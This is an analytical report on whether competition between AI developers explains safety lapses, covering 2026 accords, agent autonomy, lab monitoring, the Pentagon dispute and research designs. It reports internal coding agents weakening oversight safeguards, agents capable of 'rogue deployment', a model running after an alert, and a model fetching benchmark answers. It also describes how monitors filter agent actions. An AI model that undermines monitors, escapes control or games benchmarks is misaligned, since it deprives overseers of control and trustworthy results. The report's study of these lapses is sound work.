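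- controls on models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the company's board, which receives the reports and ensures that somebody fixes the problems

Companies should also prevent their models from hacking or accessing other systems in unintended ways. Because the controls apply during training, they could cover research models that never reach customers, which tests before release would miss.

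If all six companies pay for the same audits, none falls behind the others by doing so. But the agreement is voluntary, and each company has to trust that the others are taking the audits seriously. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about 10 people would oversee it. The companies had already adopted or promised some of the measures. Basu notes that Dario Amodei, who signed for Anthropic, called the accord only "a start".

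Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told Rugaber and colleagues that the risks would fall only with legal liability, regulation and a change to the "race dynamics" behind unsafe decisions. The accord does little about those dynamics, since none of its four layers sets a minimum testing time or lets an auditor delay a release. On the day he signed it, Trump promised not to limit AI development and described a race with China in which there would be no "second place". Companies may have felt slightly less pressure from each other, but Trump gave them no reason to expect a reward for slowing down.

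### An accusation against Anthropic

On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which accused Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control. It concluded that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". The signatories included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and Guillaume Verdon, a leading advocate of building AI as fast as possible. Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November, raising more than $81 billion, and the statement had over 1,000 signatories by 24 November, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*.

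In *‘Not a safe AI company’*, Constantin (2026) reports that the organisers accuse Anthropic of presenting self-improving AI to investors as an advantage despite its warnings, dropping its promise to pause, and lobbying to weaken AI safety bills. The statement also calls the weakening of Anthropic's safety pledges "quiet", which is unfair to the February change, since the company announced it and published its reasons the same day.

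The first charge is a real problem for any company that blames competition, because the company's own speed adds to the pressure on its rivals. Anthropic has some of the strongest models, so it can't treat the pace of the field as entirely outside its control. Staying at the front is still its choice, even if slowing down alone might achieve little, as Gan's model suggests.

The signatures add little evidence, because many signatories have no inside knowledge of Anthropic and some work for other technology companies. The statement is also about Anthropic's ambitions and public image, and does not identify a precaution that the company skipped.

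Anthropic's existing policy partly answers the charge about pauses. A revision in April had made clear that the company might stop development or release even where its remaining commitments did not require it, and the freeze that month showed that it would sometimes slow its work voluntarily. Anthropic also supports a verifiable way for the whole industry to slow down together. But until one exists, Anthropic decides whether to pause, and the signatories do not trust it with that decision.

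## How much freedom companies and armed forces give AI

The harm an AI system can do depends partly on how much people let it do without approval. Companies set a system's autonomy by deciding how many steps it may take alone and what it can access while taking them. A company might let a research agent run for a whole day inside a sealed sandbox, but require an agent with access to a customer database to get permission for every command. Armed forces make similar choices about weapons and the software that helps them find targets.

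Competition could influence these choices because approval takes time. Dropping an approval step is a safety lapse only if people could reasonably have kept it, so it matters how long approval takes and whether the delay would be easier to accept without rivals.

### What approval costs

Suppose an agent completes a task in 600 steps of six seconds each, which takes an hour. A person must approve every tenth step and takes five minutes on average to answer. The 60 approvals add five hours, so the task takes six hours instead of one. The developer then gets an agent that works ten times as fast.

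| Agent | Approval | Agent's own work | Waiting | Slowdown from approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Every 10 steps | 60 minutes | 300 minutes | 6 times |
| Ten times as fast | Every 10 steps | 6 minutes | 300 minutes | 51 times |
| Ten times as fast | Every 100 steps | 6 minutes | 30 minutes | 6 times |

When an agent works faster, people don't approve its steps any faster, so approval takes up a growing share of the time. If a new agent is ten times as fast, the developer has to let it take ten times as many steps between approvals to keep the slowdown from approval at six times.

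A lab with no competitors also loses the five hours, but it doesn't fall behind a rival. A rival that lets the original agent run without approval finishes six tasks for every one the careful lab finishes. Once both labs have the faster agent, the rival finishes 51 for every one. The careful lab may then drop some approvals even if its managers are no more willing to take risks than before.

Running several agents at once reduces the time lost, since a researcher can answer one while the others work. A developer can also require approval only for risky actions, such as deleting data or contacting an outside computer. If three of the 600 steps are risky, the waiting falls to 15 minutes. But something has to recognise the risky steps, and at the leading AI companies other AI models now do most of this work.

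### Agents that do research

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) gives some of the most detailed public figures on agents inside a lab. By mid-August, agents in the company's research organisation were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour, up from less than one before June. OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

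The company published new estimates in November, which EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) summarises.

| Time a person would need | Agents finished without help, March | Agents finished without help, October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so the figures may overstate how much the agents improved. Agents succeeded without help in 79 per cent of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but in only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to run models and serve them to users. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) adds that researchers criticised the agents' judgement and complained about "AI slop".

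People still set OpenAI's research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a model. Its agents therefore have considerable freedom within a task but little control over which tasks they do. Even within a task, a person often had to step in to guide them, doing so at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours in the six months before the September report.

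Anthropic measures autonomy on a scale from no AI involvement to work that AI does entirely alone. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Claude led about 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Led" means Claude did most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Claude did none of the measured work entirely alone. Anthropic used one copy of Claude to study how staff did each task and another to rate how automated it was, so the figure depends on Claude's judgement of its own contribution.

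### Who watches the agents

Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions in August, and at that scale it is no longer practical for people to approve every step. Checking each decision for ten seconds would take about 2.8 million hours. That is a month's full-time work for more than 17,000 people, roughly three times the number of Anthropic staff on LinkedIn.

Software does nearly all the checking. One monitor examines actions before the agents carry them out, and it blocked about one in 47,000. Another reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which the 50 or so with the highest priority go to human reviewers. This works well if the monitors rank the cases correctly, but the reviewers may never find out about ranking errors because they mainly see the highest-ranked cases.

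OpenAI gives its models more access once they leave the research environment, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Employees then use the models for ordinary work, with access to the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure. OpenAI tests a model's alignment before this step and monitors everything its frontier models produce afterwards. It also generally requires employees who use Codex to run Auto-Review, a tool in which a model picks out actions that look risky and sends them back to the employee for approval.

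For research workloads, OpenAI has built a central control that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. That is a large improvement on September, when a model kept running for two and a half hours after an alert. But the 35 seconds start only when a person or an automatic system gives the order, and many agents may be running at once. OpenAI set 10,000 agents to work together on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. In 35 seconds, that many agents run for a combined total of about 97 hours.

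Agents that work on a company's own systems can also damage its oversight. OpenAI said that two of its internal coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour, according to EconoTimes. METR studied the internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in the first half of 2026. Its *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents keep running by themselves without human knowledge. The term "minimal" does not specify how much harm such agents could have done.

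### Usefulness without rivals

A company with no competitors would still have good reason to give agents more freedom, because agents save work. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found that the number of active Codex users rose more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, growing fastest among people outside software development. The share of individual users who gave it at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. The study comes from OpenAI, which sells Codex. Still, most of these users are not trying to build the most powerful AI, so the race between labs can't be their reason for handing over longer tasks.

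OpenAI's researchers value their agents highly too. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have given up 40 per cent of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. The trade was hypothetical, and the answers don't distinguish a wish to get more done from a fear of falling behind.

Rivalry makes agents more useful to a lab because a lead in agents may grow. Mink, in *OpenAI's research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage*, argues that a lab's early access to its own models and its large computing budget could strengthen its position. The Rundown AI reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models improved at 1.9 times their historical rate on clearly defined tasks, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8, and that AI assistance probably explains most of the increase. At that rate, a lab makes almost 23 months of its former progress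 in a year, compared with about 12 if it gave up its agents. Giving them up would delay any lab's results, but a lab with rivals might also never catch up.

The estimate is uncertain, partly because of competition. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Competition can therefore weaken outside oversight even when a company invites it. However, a company that wanted the whole industry to slow down would have the same reason to withhold this information.

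Anthropic writes in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it would expect its figures on AI-led research, oversight and computing power to change if developers coordinated their pace. This supports the view that competition affects how much freedom companies give AI agents. Anthropic does not predict how large the change would be, however, so the statement does not show whether competition explains most of that freedom or only a little of it.

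OpenAI's experience suggests that usefulness is itself a strong reason to give AI systems freedom. In August the company restricted its Astra model to more secure environments because of early evidence that it had critical hacking skills. In the following week, the computing power assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent in the training workloads OpenAI analysed. Researchers offset about 85 per cent of that decline by using other models. These figures imply that total use fell by only about 2 per cent. A lab can apparently restrict its riskiest model without leaving its chips idle, though work on a weaker model may be less valuable to it.

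Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules at the same time as the company described how AI was speeding up its work. A lab under competitive pressure would behave this way, but so would one that finds its agents too useful to give up.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

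Military customers can press a developer to allow more autonomy. In early 2026 Anthropic sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that can bar a supplier from defence contracts.

The Pentagon directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. It calls for commanders and operators to be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", but does not require a person to approve each attack. Anthropic's condition on weapons would have ruled out the most autonomous use of its models. Its condition on surveillance concerned access and scale, because AI can read far more private messages than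 any human staff.

On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. In August a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains both rulings in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The Next Web reported that on 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

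The appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. A developer that keeps control of a model after delivery can correct dangerous behaviour, but military commanders may worry that the developer will switch the model off during an operation. Developers who want defence contracts may therefore offer to give up some control. Because this pressure comes from the customer, a developer with no rivals could face it too.

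According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, Anthropic's competitors OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had rejected. Nearly a thousand employees of the two companies signed a letter titled "We Will Not Be Divided", urging their employers to resist the pressure. They wrote that officials were trying to divide the companies "with fear that the other will give in", and that this strategy could work only if none of them knew where the others stood.

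The employees' argument explains the bargaining convincingly. If only one company could supply a good enough model, the Pentagon would have to accept its conditions, do without the model or compel the company to cooperate. With several suppliers, it can choose the one that sets the fewest limits. The dispute is a clearer example of competitive pressure than most of the incidents in the labs, because the rivals, the contract and the precautions at stake are all known. But the fact that OpenAI and Google negotiated does not mean that either would have accepted every use, and Anthropic kept its conditions even though it had rivals and risked a penalty.

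Google had faced a similar choice in 2018, when thousands of its workers protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to analyse drone footage. Google let the contract expire and published principles for its use of AI. The Pentagon continued the project with other suppliers, and by 2026 Maven was running on software from the data company Palantir.

### Maven and the strike on Minab

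The United States and Israel began a war on Iran on 28 February 2026. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike hit a school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed about 120 children.

Press reports citing US officials blame the strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir replied that there was no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Dario Amodei said a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

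The public record does not show whether AI proposed the school as a target, raised its priority or only processed other information about the area. Nor does it show how long the people who approved the strike spent on that decision, or who ignored which warning. "Over-reliance on AI" could mean that officers trusted a wrong recommendation, or that commanders had cut the staff who would have checked it.

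Outdated records can cause such a disaster without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. The US government blamed a targeting error and databases that did not show the embassy's current location, an explanation China rejected. AI may let an army process more targets before anyone notices that a record is old.

A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but each decision could take longer because people can work in parallel. If one officer spent an hour on each target, about 42 officers would have to be working at any time. At ten minutes per target, seven would be enough. A large army could find 42 officers, so a fast campaign does not in itself rule out careful approval.

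But even an hour's review may fail if the officer consults the same outdated database as the software. Both can then fail for the same reason, as the prompt and the network setting did in Anthropic's tests. A recent photograph of the site would be a better safeguard than a longer look at the old record. The assurance that "a human makes the final decision" is therefore weak unless that person has independent information and enough time to use it.

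If a person did approve each strike, Maven was not an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition, so Anthropic's condition on weapons would not have covered Maven, where Claude was reportedly running. A rule against letting AI fire would still have let AI shape nearly everything a person saw before firing.

The pressure to act quickly in war also differs from the pressure to win the race to build AI. A missile launcher may move or fire while an officer waits for a second opinion, so a commander wants speed even against an enemy with no advanced AI. Iran was not competing with the leading AI developers, and the rivalry with China is not needed to explain why US forces wanted to hit many targets on the first day.

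Peacetime rivalry may still have influenced decisions made before the war, such as how soon the Pentagon adopted Maven, how thoroughly it tested the system and how many people it trained to question the results. The Pentagon had months or years to make those choices. Investigators who want to know whether competition contributed to the Minab strike would learn more from them than from the pace of the first 24 hours.

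### Would a month's delay hand China the lead?

American companies often argue that slowing down would help China. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made this argument in an August essay. Open Magazine's *Zuckerberg Warns China Could Overtake US in AI Race, Urges Faster Buildout* quotes his warning that any policy slowing American model releases, "even by a month", could add significant risk to American leadership. He called AI perhaps the most competitive industry in history, in which others copy breakthroughs within months.

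American companies had the strongest public models in December 2026, and the best Chinese models with openly available weights were some months behind. The gap was small enough to worry policymakers in Washington. According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war*, Kimi K3, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, had reached frontier-level performance by early August. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, led the open-weight models on one independent index in early December, as Sebastian Raschka reports in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). These comparisons leave out the stronger models that leading labs have not released, so they don't measure the whole gap.

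Suppose American companies are six months ahead of Chinese developers. If a safety review delays each American release by a month and Chinese developers continue at full speed, the lead in public models falls to five months. It stays at five months if the American companies keep training the next model during each review. The lead would keep shrinking only if each review also stopped the research.

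If Chinese developers make part of their progress by learning from American releases, as Zuckerberg suggests, delaying a release slows them too, so the American lead shrinks by less than the length of the delay. If a third of their progress came from copying, a month's delay would reduce the lead by roughly two-thirds of a month.

A developer can also keep using its model internally while the release is delayed. If a lead grows because of research agents, as Mink argues, the company keeps that advantage during the review. It does lose a month of sales and customer feedback, which could matter if the lead is much shorter than six months. In the spring, Anthropic kept its Mythos-class models from general release for about nine weeks, twice as long as the delay Zuckerberg feared, and American models still led in December. The wait may have had some effect, but this is evidence against the idea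 that a month is likely to be decisive.

As part of his evidence, Zuckerberg wrote that countries like China were adding at least a gigawatt of nuclear capacity every other week. For China alone, that would be at least 26 gigawatts a year, more than 40 per cent of the roughly 60 gigawatts its reactors could produce in 2025, so the figure looks much too high. Even if China is building power stations faster than the United States, AI safety reviews do not stop anyone from building them in the United States.

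Meta also had an interest in looser rules, since a flexible approach to open models would give it an advantage over OpenAI and Anthropic, according to TechCentral.ie. Fortune (2026) reports that after the Trump administration promised to crack down on distillation, which means training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one, Zuckerberg asked the authorities to reconsider. Amodei wanted tighter controls because distillation was helping China develop powerful models. Someone concerned mainly with the American lead would more naturally side with Amodei on this point.

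Amodei's proposal also shows that American developers can be cautious and still keep a lead over China. He called for mandatory safety testing as well as tighter controls on chips, so that American developers could take more care without Chinese developers catching up. The plan depends on how well the controls work, and China may respond by putting more effort into making its own chips. But under the plan, developers could use the time their lead gives them to work on safety. If they can never slow down, even by a month, the lead may still bring money or military power, but it does little to make AI safer.

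Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh raise a different objection in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). They argue that talk of a race is dangerous even before a race begins, because it makes people less willing to discuss risks and share safety research. Such talk may also start a race. If American leaders announce that they must beat China, Chinese leaders have reason to speed up, which then seems to prove the Americans right.

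This could happen without either side making a technical advance, since competitive pressure depends on what people expect. A precedent is the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. Satellite photographs later showed that the United States had more, but it built up its arsenal anyway.

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's objection was stronger in 2018 than it is now, because American companies would have to compete with Moonshot's models even if everyone stopped using the word "race". The objection applies better to claims about what China will do if America slows down, since nobody has observed that. These claims matter because expectations alone can sometimes determine whether two developers race, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

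There is a little evidence that Chinese developers will sometimes give up capability for safety. The Next Web reported in October that Moonshot had removed material on cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. The score was still far above the previous model's 33 per cent. Moonshot released the weights less than two weeks later, after which it could no longer control who used them. The company may also have wanted to avoid trouble with regulators. Even so, it weakened its model while trying to catch up with American rivals, so it was not putting competition above everything else.

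## How to test whether competition explains a lapse

Someone who blames the race for safety lapses could suppose that Moonshot decided not to keep the hacking material because it wanted to reassure foreign customers. If Moonshot had kept the material, the same person could have said that it was afraid of falling behind. Because the race explanation fits both outcomes, neither outcome supports it. To test it, researchers have to state beforehand what they would expect to see if competition caused the lapse and what they would expect if something else did.

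### Predictions that could fail

If competition makes lapses more likely, developers that would lose more to a rival should skip more precautions. Lapses should also cluster around rivals' releases. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), when a competitor announces a breakthrough, other developers feel pressure to respond with their own releases and often cut short planned safety evaluations. Operators outside the race, such as government institutes and universities, should have fewer lapses when they do similar work. If people skip a precaution because of a rival, some of them should mention the rival in messages, meeting notes or revised schedules.

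Any of these predictions could fail. Labs might test for just as long after a rival's release as before it, or government testers might skip the same checks that companies do.

Competition should also affect some precautions more than others. In the racing models, and to some extent in Hill and Stein's survey of biologists, competition mainly threatened checks that took a lot of work. If a lab under pressure skips a two-minute check as often as a two-week test, forgetfulness is probably a better explanation than competition.

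Containment failures are a poor measure of safety lapses because they also depend on luck and on what the model can do. Researchers would do better to record precautions directly, such as how many days testers had, whether anyone checked the network before a run, and how long an alert went unanswered.

### Other explanations for a lapse

At least six other explanations could account for a lapse or for the containment failure that exposed it.

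| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical surprise | Failures follow jumps in models' abilities, at operators with and without rivals | Staff already had warnings about the ability or the flaw |
| Misconfiguration | Mistakes occur at a steady rate per set-up, in busy and quiet periods | Mistakes become more common when a deadline moves forward |
| Poor handling of alerts | Lapses occur where few people are on call or warnings must pass between teams | The right people understood the warning and chose to continue |
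| Shared contractor | Failures occur among one contractor's customers, whatever their position in the race | Other contractors' customers have the same failures just as often |
| Weak liability | Companies neglect harm to outsiders but guard against harm to themselves | Companies neglect their own secrets just as often |
| Wish for speed without a rival | Lapses cluster around the company's own deadlines | Lapses follow rivals' releases, whatever the company's own deadlines |

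*The AI Risk Spectrum* describes a reason to hurry that doesn't depend on having a rival, which is the pressure on public companies to show investors progress every quarter. If this pressure contributes to lapses, they should become more common towards the end of a quarter. Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, so researchers could eventually compare its precautions before and after the sale.

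Some of these explanations describe how containment failed but not why people left the weakness in place. For example, ComplexDiscovery reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 fetched benchmark answers from GitHub because its list of permitted sites was too broad. A wrong setting like this could be an ordinary slip or a sign that a team had no time to check its work. In its statement on the case at Irregular, OpenAI rules out a sophisticated escape. That makes technical surprise an unlikely explanation for the open connection, but it doesn't show whether anyone was in a hurry.

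*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly argues that competitive pressure often works through other mechanisms, such as weaker evaluation or earlier deployment, rather than starting problems by itself. It concludes that analysts have to establish these effects in each setting.

Weak liability can also combine with competition. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that the people running AI startups probably feel pressure both to keep the company in business and to win the market, and that together these pressures make them less careful about rare disasters. A startup that may go bankrupt anyway has little extra to lose from a disaster it could not pay for. To separate the two pressures, researchers could compare a startup with a company like Google, which faces many of the same rivals but has plenty of other income.

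Explanations can overlap, so asking which one is correct may be a mistake. In *Formal Bayesian Process Tracing*, Fairfield and Charman (2015) discuss a study of Latin American presidents who broke their promises to protect domestic industry. The presidents might have wanted to serve voters or to profit from corruption. Fairfield and Charman suggest comparing five possibilities: primarily one motive, primarily the other, an equal mixture, and two mixtures, each dominated by a different motive.

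An investigator could do the same with competition and poor alert handling, but would have to define "mostly". For example, the investigator might call a lapse mostly due to competition if removing competition would have cut the lapse's probability by more than half. Even then, the percentages for different causes need not add up to 100. As Gan's results showed, the share that competition explains can depend on which cause we remove first.

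### Comparing operators by exposure

The simplest design compares the precautions taken by operators that have much to lose to a rival with those taken by operators that have little to lose. It requires a measure of each operator's exposure to competition and equally detailed records of precautions from every operator.

Share prices offer one possible measure of a company's exposure to competition. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) examines how markets responded to two strong Chinese models. Around the release of Kimi K3 in July 2026, shares in the Chinese developers Zhipu AI and MiniMax fell by 35.1 per cent and 17.1 per cent respectively, while Tencent fell by 1.3 per cent and Alibaba by 0.7 per cent. All four companies develop AI models, but Tencent and Alibaba also have large businesses that can earn money from their models. If investors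 judged the exposure correctly and competition does explain safety lapses, Zhipu and MiniMax should have been more tempted than Tencent and Alibaba to cut their testing short.

The main threat to this design is that operators differ in ways other than the competitive pressure they face. Zhipu might have fewer safety staff than Alibaba, for example, and so test less even when that pressure is low. Researchers can adjust for the number of staff, but it is harder to measure how careful a company's culture is.

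Operators free of competitive pressure are also hard to find. The UK AI Security Institute has no model to sell, but it tests companies' models, so a company's release date can become the institute's deadline. A university may face no such deadline, but it rarely runs the strongest models with their safeguards removed, so it would have few containment failures even if it were careless.

### Timing studies around a rival's release

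A timing study looks at how an operator's precautions change when a rival releases a model. It compares each operator with its own past, so lasting differences between operators in size or culture are less likely to distort the result. The study requires the dates of rivals' releases, dated records of testing, and a comparison group of operators that the release should not affect.

Suppose competing labs usually test a new model for 30 days, but test for only 20 after a rival's release. Over the same period, testing at organizations outside the race falls from 30 days to 28.

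| | Before the release | After the release | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competing labs | 30 days | 20 days | −10 days |
| Bodies outside the race | 30 days | 28 days | −2 days |

The labs cut ten days, but the outside bodies cut two without having a rival. Perhaps better software made everyone's tests faster. Subtracting this common change gives the estimated effect of the rival's release:

(30 − 20) − (30 − 28) = 8 days

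Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It assumes that without the release, testing time at the labs would have fallen by the same two days as elsewhere. If the labs were automating their tests faster and would have saved seven days anyway, competition accounts for only three of the ten. The estimate could also be too low if the outside bodies were hurrying because the labs had given them less time. In that case their two days were also an effect of the release, and we should not subtract them.

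Researchers can check the assumption by looking at earlier months. If testing times at the labs and the outside bodies moved together for a year before the release, the eight-day estimate is more believable.

A second check compares how labs respond to competitors' releases with how they respond to releases that don't threaten them. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026), a study of share prices, lists the dates of 29 releases by leading developers and 36 by other companies. If competition explains shorter tests, labs should cut testing more after the first group. If they cut it equally after both, the cause may be something else, such as a busy season for the whole industry.

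Quiet periods for comparison are scarce, however. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) measured how often each developer beat its own best score on a benchmark. For the five labs that had held the global lead at some point since 2023, the typical interval between improvements was 2.6 to 4.8 months. If a lab has four rivals, each advancing every 3.5 months on average at random times, some rival advances every 27 days on average, and only about a third of days come after 30 days without a rival advance.

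The main problem with a timing study is that other events in the same weeks could explain the result. Kimi K3 came out during company earnings announcements, a wider fall in semiconductor shares and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. Taboga therefore does not treat the fall in share prices as a measure of the model's effect, or even as an upper limit on it. Anyone studying safety tests in the same period would also have to account for the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI disclosed on 21 July, five days after Kimi K3 came out. A change in a lab's testing that week could be a response to either event.

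The length of the period studied around a release also matters. DeepSeek R1 appeared on 20 January 2025, but share prices moved mainly between 24 and 27 January, after people had started using the model and outsiders had analysed it. Managers might also react late to a release, or hear about it beforehand and rush to get ahead of it. A researcher who tries several periods and reports the one with the largest effect can easily find a pattern that is only due to chance.

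Release dates may also be a poor guide to when a lab tested a model. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 a few days after Kimi K3. Taboga mentions speculation that American labs hold finished models in reserve until a rival releases one, though no public evidence confirms it. If they do, a company could respond to a rival's release within days with a model it had tested thoroughly months earlier. Researchers therefore need to know when the tests began and ended.

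The dates when companies disclose failures are even less reliable. Anthropic disclosed three incidents in late July, but the earliest dated from April (Willison, 2026), so a study based on disclosure dates would place it about three months late. Some faults also take much longer to find than others. In the cases that *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) examined, people discovered infrastructure faults within minutes or hours, while evaluation faults typically took months.

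### From shorter tests to more failures

Even if the eight-day estimate were exactly right, it would support only the claim that competition shortened testing. The example contains no evidence about whether the shorter tests led to more containment failures.

There are good reasons to expect more failures after short safety tests than after long ones. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue that outside testers with three weeks or less can often find only obvious problems, because they lack time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues note that outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 had only about a week. But they do not measure how many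 more failures followed short tests.

The effect of losing testing time depends on how hard the flaws are to find. Suppose testers have a 5 per cent chance each day of finding a given flaw. They will miss it 36 per cent of the time if they have 20 days (0.95²⁰) and 24 per cent of the time if they have 28 (0.95²⁸). Losing eight days therefore leaves about 12 more flaws undiscovered out of every 100. If the daily chance is 20 per cent, losing the same eight days leaves only about one more. If the danger is an open connection in another test environment, extra days spent testing the model before release may make no difference.

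The number of days spent testing is also an incomplete measure of care. Charnock and colleagues distinguish the time testers have from how deeply they can examine a model and how much the company tells them about it. If a lab cut ten days of testing but let testers see the model's internal activity for the first time, the new test could be better than the old one.

A company could directly measure how testing time affects serious problems by choosing at random which minor updates receive 20 days of testing and which receive 28, then counting the serious problems that appear afterwards. It would need many updates, because serious problems are rare. It would also have to search equally hard for later problems in both groups. Otherwise, one group might appear worse only because the company searched it more thoroughly.

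### Changes in a company's lead

If competition matters, a company should take more care when it is comfortably ahead than when a rival is close. To test this, researchers need to measure the company's lead repeatedly and record its precautions at the same times. They also need to know what its managers believed about the lead, because public benchmarks leave out unreleased models. A company that looks comfortably ahead from outside may know that its next model is disappointing.

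The main threat to the test is that carelessness can create a lead. In the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, players who won the race had, on average, chosen Unsafe development more often than those who lost, partly because unsafe moves were faster. Researchers should measure the lead before each decision, because if they measured only the final positions, they might conclude that being ahead makes people careless.

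Players who chose Unsafe in the first round were more likely to choose it later. Companies may have lasting habits too, so it is better to compare a company with its own past than with a rival that has always behaved differently.

A change in the lead is most useful for research when it did not result from how careful either company was. In 2026 the US government delayed models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. Each delay gave the delayed company's rivals extra time that they had not gained by cutting corners. If competition had been shortening their tests, some rivals should have used that time to test longer. The comparison is imperfect because a rival might also test more for fear that officials will delay its next model.

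### Policy changes

Researchers can also use a new rule as a test if it changes how much companies gain from moving faster. They would compare precautions before and after the rule, both at companies it covers and at companies it does not.

The White House Accord of September 2026 is not a good test of whether competition explains lapses, because in Gan's model its audits don't change how much each lab gains from speed. If lapses became rarer after the accord, the audits would be a more likely reason than weaker competition. The companies also signed it voluntarily, soon after a series of embarrassing incidents, so they might have become more careful even without it.

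The main threat to studies of policy changes is that governments often act after something has gone wrong, when companies already have reason to improve. Also, if a rule requires a precaution, companies' compliance is little evidence of whether competition was preventing them from taking it.

A better test would be a rule that limited how fast every leading lab could develop AI but did not regulate their precautions, especially if it applied to some labs earlier than others. If competition explains the short safety tests, labs would then choose to test for longer. If they waited out the extra time without testing for longer, something other than competition must have kept the tests short.

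### Following a single decision

Process tracing means testing a causal claim about one case against records of who knew what, decided what, and why. The political scientist James Mahoney explains that it can help establish that an earlier event took place, that the outcome occurred, and that the first caused the second. For a safety lapse, this means showing that managers felt pressure from a rival, that somebody left out a precaution, and that they did so because of that pressure. Commentary on AI incidents usually provides some evidence of the pressure and the missing precaution, but much less evidence that one caused the other.

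*Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) describes four kinds of test for checking an explanation against evidence. They differ in whether the explanation must pass the test to survive and whether passing is enough to confirm it. The table applies them to the claim that a rival's release caused a manager to skip a safety check.

| Test | Example of passing | If the explanation passes | If it fails |
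|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | Executives often discussed rivals that month | Slightly more believable | Slightly less believable |
| Hoop | The manager knew about the release before skipping the check | Still possible | Ruled out |
| Smoking gun | A message cancels the check because of the release | Confirmed | Somewhat less believable |
| Doubly decisive | A complete and honest record names the release as the reason | Confirmed, and other explanations ruled out | Ruled out |

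Collier warns against applying these categories rigidly. A message about a rival might be a smoking gun if the manager wrote it before the decision, but much weaker evidence if the manager wrote it afterwards as an excuse.

The method needs internal messages, schedules, meeting notes and interviews with the people who made the decision. It also needs precise questions. Fortune (2026), for example, asks why OpenAI did not stop its cybersecurity evaluation and pause training after discovering the agents' message board. For the alert of 27 June, a hoop test would check whether the on-call staff, or anyone who had set their priorities, believed that a delay would help a competitor.

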